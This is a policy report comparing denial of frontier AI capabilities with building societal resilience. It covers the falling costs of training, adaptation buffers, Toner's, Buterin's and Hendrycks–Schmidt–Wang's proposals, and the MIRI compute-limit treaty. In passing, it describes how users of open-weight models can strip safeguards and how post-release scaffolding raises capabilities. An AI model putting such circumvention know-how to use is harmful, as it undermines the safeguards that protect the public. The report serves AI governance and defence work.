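# Restricting the Most Capable AI While Preparing Society for What Has Already Spread

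## Restricting the strongest systems while preparing for the rest

Some strategies for limiting the misuse of artificial intelligence combine restrictions by governments and companies on access to the most capable systems with efforts to prepare society for the abilities that anyone can already obtain. They do both because of how AI spreads. A dangerous ability, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software, usually appears first in a few systems that are expensive to build and later becomes cheap to obtain, sometimes soon afterward.

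Harmless abilities spread in the same way, and their prices are easier to follow. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that training a program to sort the photographs of ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The computing for OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of that. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 29 organisations had by then trained 56 models with more computation than GPT-3 had needed. Abilities can spread this way without theft or leaks, because other people become able to build the systems themselves.

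### Weights, compute and the two tiers

An AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that are set during training and determine how the model turns an input into an output. A developer can keep the weights private and let people use the model over the internet. The developer can then block harmful requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. A developer can also publish the weights for anyone to download, run and modify, which makes the system an open-weight model. (Most open-weight models are not fully open source, because their developers withhold the training code and data.) Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that users of an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, and that the developer cannot monitor what they do with it. The developer also cannot recall the model, because copies remain on private machines even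 if a hosting site deletes its own.

Training an AI model takes compute, meaning the chips, software and data centres that do the calculation. The amount used is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplications. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, was the first model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Leading models now cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. Running a finished model takes far less compute. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips for training, but a handful can run a copy. The weights of the top open models take up about one terabyte, roughly the capacity of a cheap portable drive. Training is therefore most of the barrier to having a frontier model, and anyone who obtains the weights can skip it.

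Denial here means keeping a capability away from people who might misuse it, by controlling weights, chips or access. Resilience is society's ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to harm, whoever holds the capability. Bernardi and colleagues offer a useful way to distinguish the two, with a chain that runs from an AI capability's development to its diffusion, its use, an initial harm and that harm's wider impact. Denial acts on development and diffusion. Resilience takes the capability and its spread as given and tries to reduce their effects at the later stages.

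Their example is a criminal who uses a language model to write convincing emails that trick a company's staff into giving up passwords. A developer practising denial would train its model to refuse, or would cut off the account. The company can make staff contact details harder to find, teach staff to recognise such emails, limit how many employees can open sensitive files, and leave misleading documents on its servers so that a successful thief learns less. None of these steps depends on which model the criminal used or whether its developer was careful. The authors compare the two approaches to cutting emissions and building sea walls in climate policy. They also note that denial is imprecise, because a model that will not discuss virology frustrates students and vaccine researchers as well as terrorists.

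At any given time, AI systems fall into two groups. The restricted tier contains systems that developers withhold or offer only under control. The diffused tier contains systems and abilities that anyone with modest means can obtain and run without supervision. The tier boundary is the rule for which systems belong in the restricted tier, and it may be based on training compute, demonstrated abilities or the user's identity. A system can move from the restricted tier to the diffused tier without changing, either because its developer publishes it or because someone else builds and publishes an equivalent.

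### Why the leaders stay ahead while older abilities spread

Pilz and colleagues explain why falling costs need not erase the lead of the biggest developers. Their model starts with the amount of money, i, that a developer spends on training. The price of hardware determines how many operations that money buys, h(i). The quality of the available algorithms determines how well an AI model trained with that many operations performs, p = a(h(i)). Both h and a improve every year. They call the combined relation between money and performance compute efficiency, and an increase in it has two simultaneous effects.

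The access effect means that reaching a given level of performance takes less investment over time. The performance effect means that a given investment produces higher performance over time. On a graph of performance against investment, an improvement shifts the whole curve. The access effect is that shift measured leftward, and the performance effect is the same shift measured upward.

New dangers tend to appear first among a few rich developers and then spread to others with less money. For example, a dangerous capability X might require a level of performance that nobody can reach at first. After one round of improvements, a large investor at the frontier can reach it. After another, a mid-sized company with a smaller budget can too, but by then the large investor has moved on, perhaps to a more dangerous capability Y. An individual, with the smallest budget, reaches X a round later.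 In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz call the time between a capability's first appearance and its reproduction by many poorer groups the critical period, and they expect it to be short.

This picture is deliberately simple. Its stated assumptions are that each actor's spending stays constant from year to year, that all actors benefit equally from better hardware and algorithms, and that nobody can use a model they did not train.

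Relaxing the first two assumptions mostly helps the leaders, who keep increasing their spending and share little about their methods. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026, shows frontier training costs growing 3.5-fold a year. OpenAI described the design and data of GPT-2 in some detail in 2019, but published almost nothing of the kind about GPT-4 four years later. However, where an ability has a performance ceiling, the followers catch up and stay level. Programs that read handwritten digits, for example, have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so even a developer with a thousand times the budget can gain only a fraction of a percent.

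Some specialised biological models are small, which makes them an exception to the rule that dangerous abilities appear first in the models of the biggest spenders. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, a thousandth of what GPT-3 took in the same year. If a dangerous ability first appeared in a model of that size, many groups could build one like it from the first day, and there would be hardly any restricted tier.

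### How long an actor has to wait

The access effect can be turned into a rough number of years. Suppose that a capability costs C to train today and that the cost falls by a factor r every year. After t years the cost is C/rᵗ. An actor who can spend B reaches the capability when that cost has come down to B, which happens after

t = ln(C/B) / ln(r) years.

If a capability costs $1 billion today and its cost falls tenfold a year, an actor with $100 million can afford it in one year and an actor with $1 million in three. If the cost falls only threefold a year, they must wait about 2.1 and 6.3 years. The table also includes a slower and a faster case.

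| Yearly fall in training cost (r) | Wait with $100 million | Wait with $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3.3 years | 10 years |
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 6.3 years |
| 10-fold | 1 year | 3 years |
| 50-fold | 0.6 years | 1.8 years |

Because the formula contains logarithms, money matters less than one might expect. If the cost falls tenfold each year, an actor a hundred times poorer than another waits only two years longer, and doubling the initial cost would delay access by less than four months. Nuclear weapons are different because the amount of uranium in a bomb does not fall tenfold each year. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* points out that nonproliferation was at least somewhat enforceable because a bomb depends on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck.

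The values of r in the table are illustrations, and nobody knows the true value very precisely. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that the training compute needed for a fixed capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. An influential 2024 estimate was threefold. The estimates rest on few data points because developers rarely disclose how much compute they used, and tests of ability go out of date too quickly for long comparisons. Most estimates also miss much of the improvement that now comes from post-training, the refinement of a model after its main training run.

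Those estimates are in operations and the formula is in dollars, so r must also include the falling price of chips. Epoch AI estimates that chip performance per dollar has risen 49% a year since 2023. Multiplying a tenfold annual fall in compute by a 1.49-fold gain in hardware gives an r of nearly 15, which cuts the three-year wait to about 2.6 years. A growing budget also shortens the wait. If the actor with $1 million doubles its spending every year while r stays at 10, it waits 2.3 years.

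A single constant r may be too simple. Epoch AI discusses experiments in which the saving from a modern model design, compared with an older one, grew with the size of the training run, from about 6-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 26-fold at thirty times that scale. If this holds generally, new methods help big runs most, and the cost of a capability may fall more slowly as it comes within reach of small budgets. The actors with the smallest budgets would then wait longer than the formula indicates.

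Distillation, by contrast, can shorten the wait. It trains one model on another's outputs, which can pass on ability without any theft of weights. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the ability of the model it learned from and used about 3% of the training compute. At r = 10, a reduction of that size equals a year and a half of ordinary progress. But only an actor who can already query a stronger model can use distillation, so how much it shortens the wait depends partly on who gets access to the restricted tier and on what terms.

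The better-known fall in the price of using AI should not be used for r, because a low running price does not help someone who cannot get the model. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the price of running a model to reach a given test score falls 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a 75% score on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question; less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. The price drops fastest just after a level of performance first appears, possibly because companies can charge a premium until competitors arrive. *The Price of Progress* (2025), which looked only at open-weight models and removed the effect of falling hardware prices, attributes only about a threefold yearly decline to better algorithms. Running prices matter a lot once a model is available, because they determine how many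 copies an attacker or a defender can afford.

### One publisher is enough

The third assumption, that actors have only the models they train, fails most completely. Once any well-funded developer publishes the weights of a model with capability X, everyone has X, regardless of their own training budget.

If a capability costs $1 billion to train today and that cost falls tenfold each year, a hobbyist with $10,000 would need to wait five years to train such a model. But if a company with $100 million trains one after a year and publishes it immediately, the hobbyist can have it then too, and needs only the hardware or rented cloud time to run it. If the company waits six months before publishing, the hobbyist waits eighteen months. If the leading developer publishes on the first day, there is no wait at all. The restricted period therefore ends worldwide when the first developer publishes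 such a model, even if every other company keeps its own closed. At the start of 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones, which is much closer to the one-year wait in this example than to the five-year wait.

Models can also become public without their developers intending it. Meta's Llama model leaked online a week after the company began giving it to researchers on request. Theft is harder to assess. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed case as of December 2025, but thought that the security of AI data centres might not withstand the most sophisticated attackers. Any one of these routes is enough, so the real wait is the wait for the fastest route. The cost formula gives an upper limit on that wait for any chosen values of r and B.

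### Whether there is time to adapt

Delay helps this strategy only if people use it to prepare. The adaptation buffer, a term from Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, is the time between when people know a dangerous capability is coming and when it becomes widely available. The adaptation time is how long society needs to put adequate defences against that capability in place. The strategy works for a given capability if the adaptation time is no longer than the adaptation buffer.

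The buffer begins when the danger is known, which can be before the first model is trained, so good forecasting lengthens it, as secrecy does. In the example with the $100 million publisher, six months' warning before the first billion-dollar model would make the buffer eighteen months instead of twelve. A defence that takes two years to build would still come six months too late. But Pilz and colleagues observe that developers may overlook what their own models can do, and that some dangerous abilities may be discovered only after the public, including malicious users, has the model. In that case the buffer is zero, however large the developer's technical lead was. If there is a warning but work on a defence starts eight months after it, those eight months of the buffer are lost.

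Adaptation times are harder to estimate than costs. Bengio and colleagues list plausible measures, from screening orders for synthetic DNA to keeping offline backups of computer systems, but find little concrete evidence of how well any of them works against AI-assisted harm. The adaptation time also depends on the restricted tier, because leading developers can use their strongest models for defence, for instance by finding and repairing software flaws before others can exploit them with weaker models. How much this helps depends on the size of the gap between the two tiers and on whether attackers have the advantage in that field. Pilz and colleagues doubt that it would always be enough in biology, because even an excellent protein model might not readily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a slightly worse one. Adapting to a danger like that could take longer than any available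 buffer.

Openness complicates this scheme because it may also shorten the adaptation time, since the release that ends the buffer also gives defenders the model. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), the net result depends on whether defenders adapt faster than open models improve and attackers obtain them. On that view, no fixed level of ability is dangerous in itself, and a release that one society could absorb might be unacceptable in another, or in the same society a year earlier.

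The condition has to hold for each new dangerous capability. While hospitals and power companies are still preparing for capability X, the performance effect is bringing the leading developers to Y, so the buffers overlap and the preparations draw on the same engineers and public money. A society that takes eighteen months to adapt to each new danger can still fall behind if a new one arrives every six months.

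Some people favour restricting the strongest systems while preparing for the rest because they expect restriction to provide a limited but usable amount of time to prepare. Others think some dangers would outlast any preparation, so they want to deny access indefinitely. A third group believes that restriction gains little time and that open models help defenders adapt sooner, so they would put resilience first and leave the models open.

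## The case for delaying the spread and using the time

Toner, director of strategy at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and a former member of OpenAI's board, made the case for the combined strategy in April 2025. She starts from premises she shares with people who want much stricter control. AI is getting better at programming and scientific research, and at some point could make it much easier to hack critical infrastructure or release a new biological weapon. There are enough malicious groups that somebody will try. Society cannot reliably stop them now, and a single success could kill thousands or even millions of people.

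Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang accept these premises too, and conclude in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that malicious actors must never get access to such systems. Toner thinks a serious attempt to enforce this would fail and do a lot of damage to people's freedom. She objects to relying indefinitely on tracking chips, securing weights or training models to refuse harmful requests, though she doesn't object to these measures in principle.

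### Frontier targets and fixed-capability targets

A frontier target is a policy aim that concerns whichever AI systems are the most capable at the time, such as knowing how close companies are to human-level AI. A government with this aim can concentrate on the few largest training runs each year. A fixed-capability target concerns one set level of ability, such as enough to help a novice engineer smallpox in a garage. The cost of a model with that ability falls over time, so a government that wants to stop novices from doing this has to watch more people every year.

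A policy can work for restricting the most capable AI but be useless for restricting a fixed level of capability. Export controls on advanced chips may limit who can build a cluster of hundreds of thousands of them, but they will not stop someone from putting eight in a basement. Bernardi and colleagues similarly expect restrictions on an absolute level of capability to apply to ever smaller actors, perhaps including private citizens one day, but think restrictions based on relative performance may remain feasible for longer.

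Toner shows where controlling a fixed capability leads by imagining a world in which building a nuclear bomb takes less uranium and less enrichment every year. At first, inspectors could track large stocks of uranium and the advanced plants that enrich it. Eventually they would have to investigate anyone with a large enough plot of land, because soil naturally contains a little uranium.

AI regulators would face the same problem. If a capability costs $1 billion today and gets ten times cheaper each year, they can begin by watching a handful of rich organisations, but after five years they would have to watch everyone who can spend $10,000.

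Control also becomes less effective as the number of actors grows, because a single release ends the restriction for everybody. If each organisation with the capability has a 2% chance of publishing or leaking it in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of a year without a release is about 90% with five organisations, 36% with fifty, and almost zero with five hundred. The 2% is invented, but any constant risk per organisation produces the same pattern.

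How quickly AI capabilities spread depends on how quickly costs fall. Toner writes that a system that needed a world-class cluster can often run on a laptop with a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. If costs only halved each year, people with small budgets might have to wait a decade, and a delay that long could justify very intrusive restrictions. Her argument is therefore weaker if efficiency improves more slowly.

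Some people object that the frontier is what matters even for misuse, because defenders with the strongest models can beat attackers with weaker ones. Toner agrees that this could partly work in some cases, but she sees it as one way to use the time before a capability spreads, not as a reason to try to stop the spread altogether.

### Two ways to lengthen the buffer

Toner proposes instead to treat the time between when frontier models gain a capability and when everyone can get it as an adaptation buffer, and to use it to prepare. Leading companies already keep their newest models private, and openly available equivalents follow months or years later. She considers this lag valuable and supports limited, targeted efforts to extend it by delaying the spread.

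The other way is to see the danger earlier. AI companies run uplift trials, which measure how much better people do at a harmful task with a model's help than without it. When OpenAI released its Deep Research tool in early 2025, it reported that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Toner considered this a clear enough forecast. She argued that the buffer for that capability had already begun, and that work on defences should have begun at the same time.

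Some useful signs come even before a model exists. Bernardi and colleagues suggest that governments collect reports on computing use and register large training runs, which would show where new abilities are likely to appear. They also recommend staged release, in which a developer widens access to a model gradually and watches how people use it. In at least one case, a forecast has led to early work. Two American research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, invested in hardening infrastructure because they expected AI that finds software flaws to become common.

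A month of extra warning adds as much to the buffer as a month of extra delay, but the drawbacks are very different. According to *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026), delay holds back the benefits of new models, makes it harder for outsiders to check developers' claims about them, and divides the world into those who have access and those who do not. Forecasting does not require withholding anything from anyone, though a wrong forecast can waste money on defences against a danger that never comes.

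Early warning can replace delay for only some of the preparations defenders need to make. A health ministry can stockpile masks based on a forecast. But a software company that wants to use a new model to find flaws in its own code has to wait until the model exists, and then needs time to use it before attackers get something similar.

### What to do with the time

For software, Toner proposes a very large programme to teach critical infrastructure operators about the attacks they are likely to face and help them change their security practices. She wants incentives for companies to build the abilities of the best models into widely used defensive software before attackers can use the same abilities. She also wants plans for how the whole economy would respond to and recover from major attacks.

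For biology, she suggests screening access to important materials and services, as some sellers of synthetic DNA screen their orders. Governments would stockpile protective equipment and expand disease monitoring. They would also invest in treatments that work against many pathogens, such as broad-spectrum antivirals or a universal flu vaccine, and in factories that can quickly increase production. Toner, who is not an expert in either field, says these are probably not the right recommendations. She offers them to show the scale of the work and how much of it has nothing to do with AI.

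She returned to this in a podcast interview, Cognitive Revolution's *Helen Toner*, where she objected to considering only whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. A lot also depends on ordinary matters such as how early the FBI detects a plot. Even where AI tools help, water treatment plant operators need a finished product they can use without knowing much about AI, and access to the most advanced model will not give them one.

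Attackers face fewer obstacles than defenders. A teenager can try a new model as soon as it is released, but thousands of American infrastructure companies have very old code and complicated rules about which equipment they can update and when. Toner therefore expects a dangerous transition even if AI eventually favours defenders, for example by helping programmers prove mathematically that their software behaves as intended.

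Anthropic gave its restricted model Mythos to a small group of organisations in April 2026. Ee and Kraprayoon, writing afterwards, worry that such head starts will be wasted. They compare restricted access to a lockdown. China kept Covid-19 under control within its borders for about two years but did not use that time well enough. Its vaccines were less potent than the Western mRNA ones, too few elderly people took them, and a wave of deaths followed when the restrictions ended.

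Their proposal is modelled on Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that hurried Covid-19 vaccines into production. A government would first decide which defenders need help most, starting with energy, water, transport, communications and the software that many sectors share. It would then pay for adapting general models into tools for particular settings. ARPA-H is already spending more than $40 million on automated tools for finding and repairing flaws in hospital systems, and one of its teams is building a simulated hospital to test them in. Finally, engineers would work inside the organisations that cannot install the tools themselves.

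Markets may be slow to do this because hospitals, utilities and ports are a small and fragmented group of customers with little money for security, and they compete with banks for the same specialists. So far the difficulty of hacking has partly protected them, since skilled attackers were scarce and had better targets. Cheap AI removes some of that protection.

Denial and resilience also compete for money and political attention. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that a focus on keeping models from bad actors may divert money and attention from upgrading the systems those actors would attack. This is a serious objection to the combined strategy in practice, because a single company can decide to restrict a model, while repairing thousands of old computer systems takes years and attracts little notice. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cautions,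 conversely, against letting preparation replace efforts to reduce the danger at its source.

### Avoiding, defending against and remedying harm

Toner's lists don't include a way to find what is missing from them. Bernardi and colleagues offer one, based on their chain from an AI capability's development to its wider impact. Once a capability has spread, society can still act at three points. Avoidance makes harmful use harder or less worthwhile for the person considering it. Defence makes the attempts that still occur less likely to succeed. Remedy limits the damage from those that succeed.

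In one of their cases, a terrorist group uses AI to attack critical infrastructure. The use is searching for flaws in, say, the computers that run a power grid, and trying to exploit them. The initial harm is the loss of power. This step is easy to imagine, because hackers working for states have already cut off electricity in Ukrainian cities without help from AI. The wider impact includes deaths in hospitals, economic losses and possibly a conflict between countries.

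To avoid cyberterrorist attacks, governments could agree to track and prosecute the attackers together, and get better at detecting intruders before they act. The threat of punishment may not work very well, because small groups have less to fear from retaliation than states do. Defence therefore matters more, and operators can use AI to find and repair flaws and can share information about attacks. To limit the harm from attacks that succeed, hospitals can keep backup generators, cities can practise restarting the grid, and compensation schemes can spread the cost.

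A little arithmetic shows why it helps to work at several points. If attackers make n attempts a year, each succeeds with probability p, and a success causes an average loss L, the expected yearly loss is

D = n × p × L.

Avoidance lowers the number of attempts (n), defence lowers their chance of success (p), and remedy lowers the loss from each success (L). With 20 attempts a year, a 10% chance of success and a loss of $500 million per success, the expected annual loss (D) is $1 billion. Halving all three reduces it to $125 million. If AI then made attempts five times as common, the expected loss would rise to $625 million, still below the original $1 billion. These numbers are only illustrative, and an average doesn't show how severe a rare disaster could be. The measures can also fail together, since an attack that cuts communications makes both detection and repair harder.

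The chain also helps to decide when denial is worth its drawbacks. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (2023), by Anderljung and Hazell, recommends considering restrictions on a capability when measures at later stages do not work well enough, the possible harm is large and a targeted restriction exists. Governments restrict access to nuclear weapons partly because defending against them is so hard. By the same reasoning, the abilities that stay in a restricted tier longest should be those for which p and L are hardest to lower.

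Bernardi and colleagues do not say how likely their cases are or how well the suggested measures would work. They want society to repeatedly identify risks, choose responses, carry them out and measure the results. They call the capacity to do this "resilience", which is a narrower meaning than the one in this report. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) builds on their work and tries to make this capacity measurable, starting from a specific shock and the social capacities that might affect how well people cope with it. Without such a measure, nobody can say whether the adaptation time for a given danger is shorter than the buffer.

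History gives some reason to expect societies to adapt, but much less reason to expect them to do it quickly. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a plain-language account of the framework, uses the example of cars. Road deaths rose with the number of vehicles for much of the twentieth century, then began to fall around 1970 even though the number of vehicles kept growing. Seatbelts, airbags, crumple zones, speed limits and changed attitudes to drink-driving contributed. But people took decades to adapt to cars, and did so mostly after the deaths had occurred, whereas the combined strategy requires them to do something comparable in a year or two, before the harm occurs.

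### Keeping denial in reserve

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposes a version in which defence is the normal policy and denial is an emergency measure. In *d/acc* (2025), he argues for speeding up technologies that protect people without giving more power to a central authority. His examples include better indoor air, open-source vaccines and more secure software. The "d" stands for decentralised, democratic, differential and defensive.

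The criticism Buterin found most compelling came from people who work on AI safety. They said that building better defences might be enough if powerful AI were fifty years away, but it could arrive in three years, with superintelligence three years later. In that case, somebody also has to slow the dangerous part of AI development. Buterin's first response is legal liability, including for the owners of equipment that an AI hacks and uses to cause a catastrophe. That would give companies everywhere a reason to secure their machines.

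If liability proved too weak, he would want the ability to reduce the world's available computing power by about 90–99% for one or two years. Manufacturers would put a special chip into industrial-scale AI hardware, and the hardware would keep running only if it received a signature every week from each of three major international bodies, at least one of which would have no military ties. Consumer devices would be exempt.

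The signatures would be the same for every machine, so the bodies could not keep one country's data centre running without keeping all of them running. This is meant to prevent exemptions for armies and favoured companies. It also means any one of the three bodies could stop the world's AI data centres by refusing to sign. Buterin argues that the system would do developers little harm until then, and that a year of emergency effort could accomplish as much as a century of complacency.

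The length of the delay from such a cut again depends on efficiency. If better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given capability tenfold a year, a 90% cut sets developers back by about one year and a 99% cut by about two. If the yearly gain is only threefold, the setbacks are about 2.1 and 4.2 years. Research also needs computing power, so the cut would probably slow progress on algorithms, and the delay might be longer.

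Buterin designed the brake mainly against superintelligent AI, and it works less well against ordinary misuse. Small models that people had already downloaded would keep running on home computers, while defenders who relied on large data centres would lose their best tools. He calls both liability and the brake "temporary stopgaps", because what takes a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years. Like Toner, he thinks delay is useful only if people build lasting defences in the meantime.

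### When the time may run out

Toner does not promise that her strategy will work. The buffer for a given danger may simply be too short, or the adaptation may prove too hard. Hacking is the first test of this, and in June 2026 Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, read a joint warning by the Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies as an admission that powerful offensive abilities can no longer be kept to benign users. (The Five Eyes are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.)

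She is even more pessimistic about a world in which several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic disruption and international turmoil. Ee and Kraprayoon think trouble usually comes this way, with rapid change overwhelming institutions that could have coped with any single capability.

She also worries that someone may discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, explain how that could happen without the developer training the model any further. People can let a model compute for longer on each problem. They can also build software around it that gives it tools or divides the work among several copies, or combine it with data or equipment that the developer never had, such as a government's secret list of software flaws.

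New techniques can make an existing model much more capable. One new method of using extra computation brought Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, level with bigger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. Building software around a model costs little compared with training one, and anyone can copy a published method. A model could therefore pass every safety test at its release, and a year later a new technique could immediately give a dangerous capability to everyone who had downloaded it.

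People can exaggerate this danger, since the underlying model still limits what any technique can achieve, and many of the best-known demonstrations used models at or near the frontier. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that as the abilities open to everyone improve, more people can reach a dangerous result even if the frontier doesn't advance. They suggest that developers test what an attacker with given resources could get out of a model in a given time, and keep testing after release. Developers may be able to forecast gains from extra computation, which follow fairly regular trends. Gains from new surrounding software are harder to predict, and the buffer for those could be close to zero.

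Toner also limits her argument to misuse. She is much less confident that adaptation would help against an AI takeover, because people have long experience of bad actors getting dangerous tools from new technologies but no experience of machines more capable than themselves.

### A shorter delay than it sounds

Toner and the supporters of nonproliferation may disagree less than their language suggests. When she presses supporters, she often finds they want to delay open releases by a year or two, keep China from stealing American models and let defenders adapt before attackers get access. Many of them worry about AI takeover at least as much as misuse, and expect AI to advance so quickly that nonproliferation would matter only briefly. She suspects they talk about terrorists and hackers because those dangers sound more respectable. As a result, their audience hears a proposal for permanent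 and invasive control, and argues against that.

As far as Toner can tell, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want indefinite control. Someone who wants a two-year delay can agree with them about securing the weights of this year's best model. They would disagree once a small company can afford to train an equivalent model. The supporter of delay would rely on the defences built in the meantime, while Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would have to extend the controls to that company.

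## The case for denying dangerous capability indefinitely

Governments have spent decades keeping nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists, and nobody expects them to stop. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose that governments treat the most dangerous AI the same way. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang heads AI at Meta. They plan separately for great powers and for rogue actors, by which they mean terrorist groups and small pariah states. They expect great powers to restrain one another by threatening to sabotage any AI project that looks like a bid for dominance. Terrorists are less predictable and may ignore threats, so the plan is to limit what they can do.

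The three authors want firm limits only on abilities that favour attackers and could cause a catastrophe. If a technology favours attackers but can only do local damage, they consider it debatable whether to restrict it. If it helps defenders more than attackers, they would let it spread widely.

### Why defence may never be good enough

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang put attacks on infrastructure in this last group, along with biological weapons. A hacker who controlled enough digital thermostats could switch them on and off every few minutes, and the power surges could burn out transformers that take years to replace. Operators often leave flaws in infrastructure systems unrepaired for years or even decades because they can't interrupt the service, the software's maker has gone out of business, or other equipment works only with the old version. Operators have to find every flaw, since an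 attacker needs only one that they missed.

Even a very good defence may not be enough if a single successful attack would be a disaster. If a defence stops 99% of attempts and the attempts are independent, it has a 97% chance of stopping them all when there are three, but only a 37% chance when there are a hundred. A bank could absorb the occasional loss, but if the hundred attempts were to cause an engineered pandemic, at least one would probably succeed. Denial is meant to keep the number of capable attackers closer to three than to a hundred.

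The paper also points out that nobody can recall model weights after their release. It argues that publicly releasing a model that can help build weapons of mass destruction may be far worse than having a rival superpower steal it, because terrorists are much more likely than the superpower to use it for that purpose. When people are unsure how dangerous a model is, a government has good reason to wait, since it can still allow the release later but can't reverse it.

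These arguments support indefinite denial better for some dangers than for others. Money and engineers can speed up slow repairs, so the infrastructure example could equally support a delay of several years. The case for indefinite denial is stronger where nobody knows how to build an adequate defence, as may be true of some engineered pathogens.

### Chips, weights and safeguards

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes three measures against rogue actors. One of them, compute security, means tracking advanced chips and preventing smuggling. Sellers would need a licence that identifies the chips and the buyer, and owners would have to report every resale or move. Inspectors would check the declared stock against the chips in the data centre, with help from tamper-evident cameras. They would also supervise the disposal of old chips, so that nobody could declare chips broken and then sell them.

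The authors expect features built into the chips to reduce smuggling but not end it. A chip can work out its location to within tens or hundreds of kilometres by measuring how long signals take to arrive from several known places, which is usually enough to identify the country. It could switch itself off if someone moved it across a forbidden border, or if it did not regularly receive a new cryptographic authorisation. Manufacturers could also limit which other chips it connects to, making it harder to assemble a large cluster from smuggled parts.

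The second measure, information security, protects model weights and research ideas from hackers and from insiders who might leak them. The authors want companies to be able to resist well-funded terrorists and employees who believe in open access. They do not aim to keep out the most capable states, which they think would take years and drive away foreign researchers. They also want an international agreement against releasing the weights of any model with the skills of an expert virologist.

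The third, which they call AI security, covers models that the public uses through a developer's service. Developers train these models to refuse dangerous requests, filter inputs and outputs, and add mechanisms that interrupt a model when its internal processing involves weapons. Some protected models have withstood tens of thousands of attempts to bypass their safeguards before one succeeded. Virologists with a legitimate need could get fuller access after an identity check. Governments would test the safeguards, and developers would be presumed partly liable if someone used their model to do great harm.

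The three measures depend on one another. Tracking chips makes it harder for a terrorist group to train its own model, but a group that obtains finished weights needs only a few chips to run them and can avoid the safeguards on a hosted service. Denial therefore depends mostly on keeping the weights private in every country with a capable developer. Proponents argue that China would cooperate out of self-interest, as the United States and Russia did when they secured Soviet nuclear material in the 1990s. So far, companies in both countries have released the weights of many models, including DeepSeek-R1 from China and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B from the United States.

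### Why the compute limit has to fall

A government that wants to hold back a fixed capability can limit how much compute anyone may use to train a model. As better algorithms reduce the compute that the capability requires, the limit has to fall at the same rate.

If the government leaves the limit unchanged, the limit will still restrict the largest training runs, but developers will eventually reach the dangerous capability legally.

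*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) shows what such limits might look like. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, who wrote it, work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival. Their draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also proposed a worldwide moratorium and borrowed from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

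Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers would need approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and inspectors from both countries would have to agree in writing before such a run began. Smaller runs would be unrestricted. People could keep using existing models, many of which are already public, but could not use more than 10²³ FLOP to train them further.

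The 10²⁴ limit is lower than what some developers had already used; training DeepSeek-V3 took about three times as much. The authors chose a low number because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, and to leave a margin for better algorithms. They note that the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 also set limits below existing levels, which forced the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

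Parties to the agreement would also have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips in a declared facility open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At full speed, they take about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and about two years to perform 10²⁴, so cheating with an undeclared cluster of that size would be slow.

The wait gets shorter as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, after two years the same 16 chips could reach the original level in under three months. The table shows how far both limits would have to fall to keep the same capability out of reach, with Epoch AI's best guess of a tenfold fall for comparison.

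| Years after the start | Training limit, 3-fold fall | Largest undeclared cluster, 3-fold fall | Training limit, 10-fold fall | Largest undeclared cluster, 10-fold fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ FLOP | 16 H100s | 10²⁴ FLOP | 16 H100s |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 5.3 | 10²³ | 1.6 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 1.8 | 10²² | 0.16 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 0.6 | 10²¹ | 0.016 |

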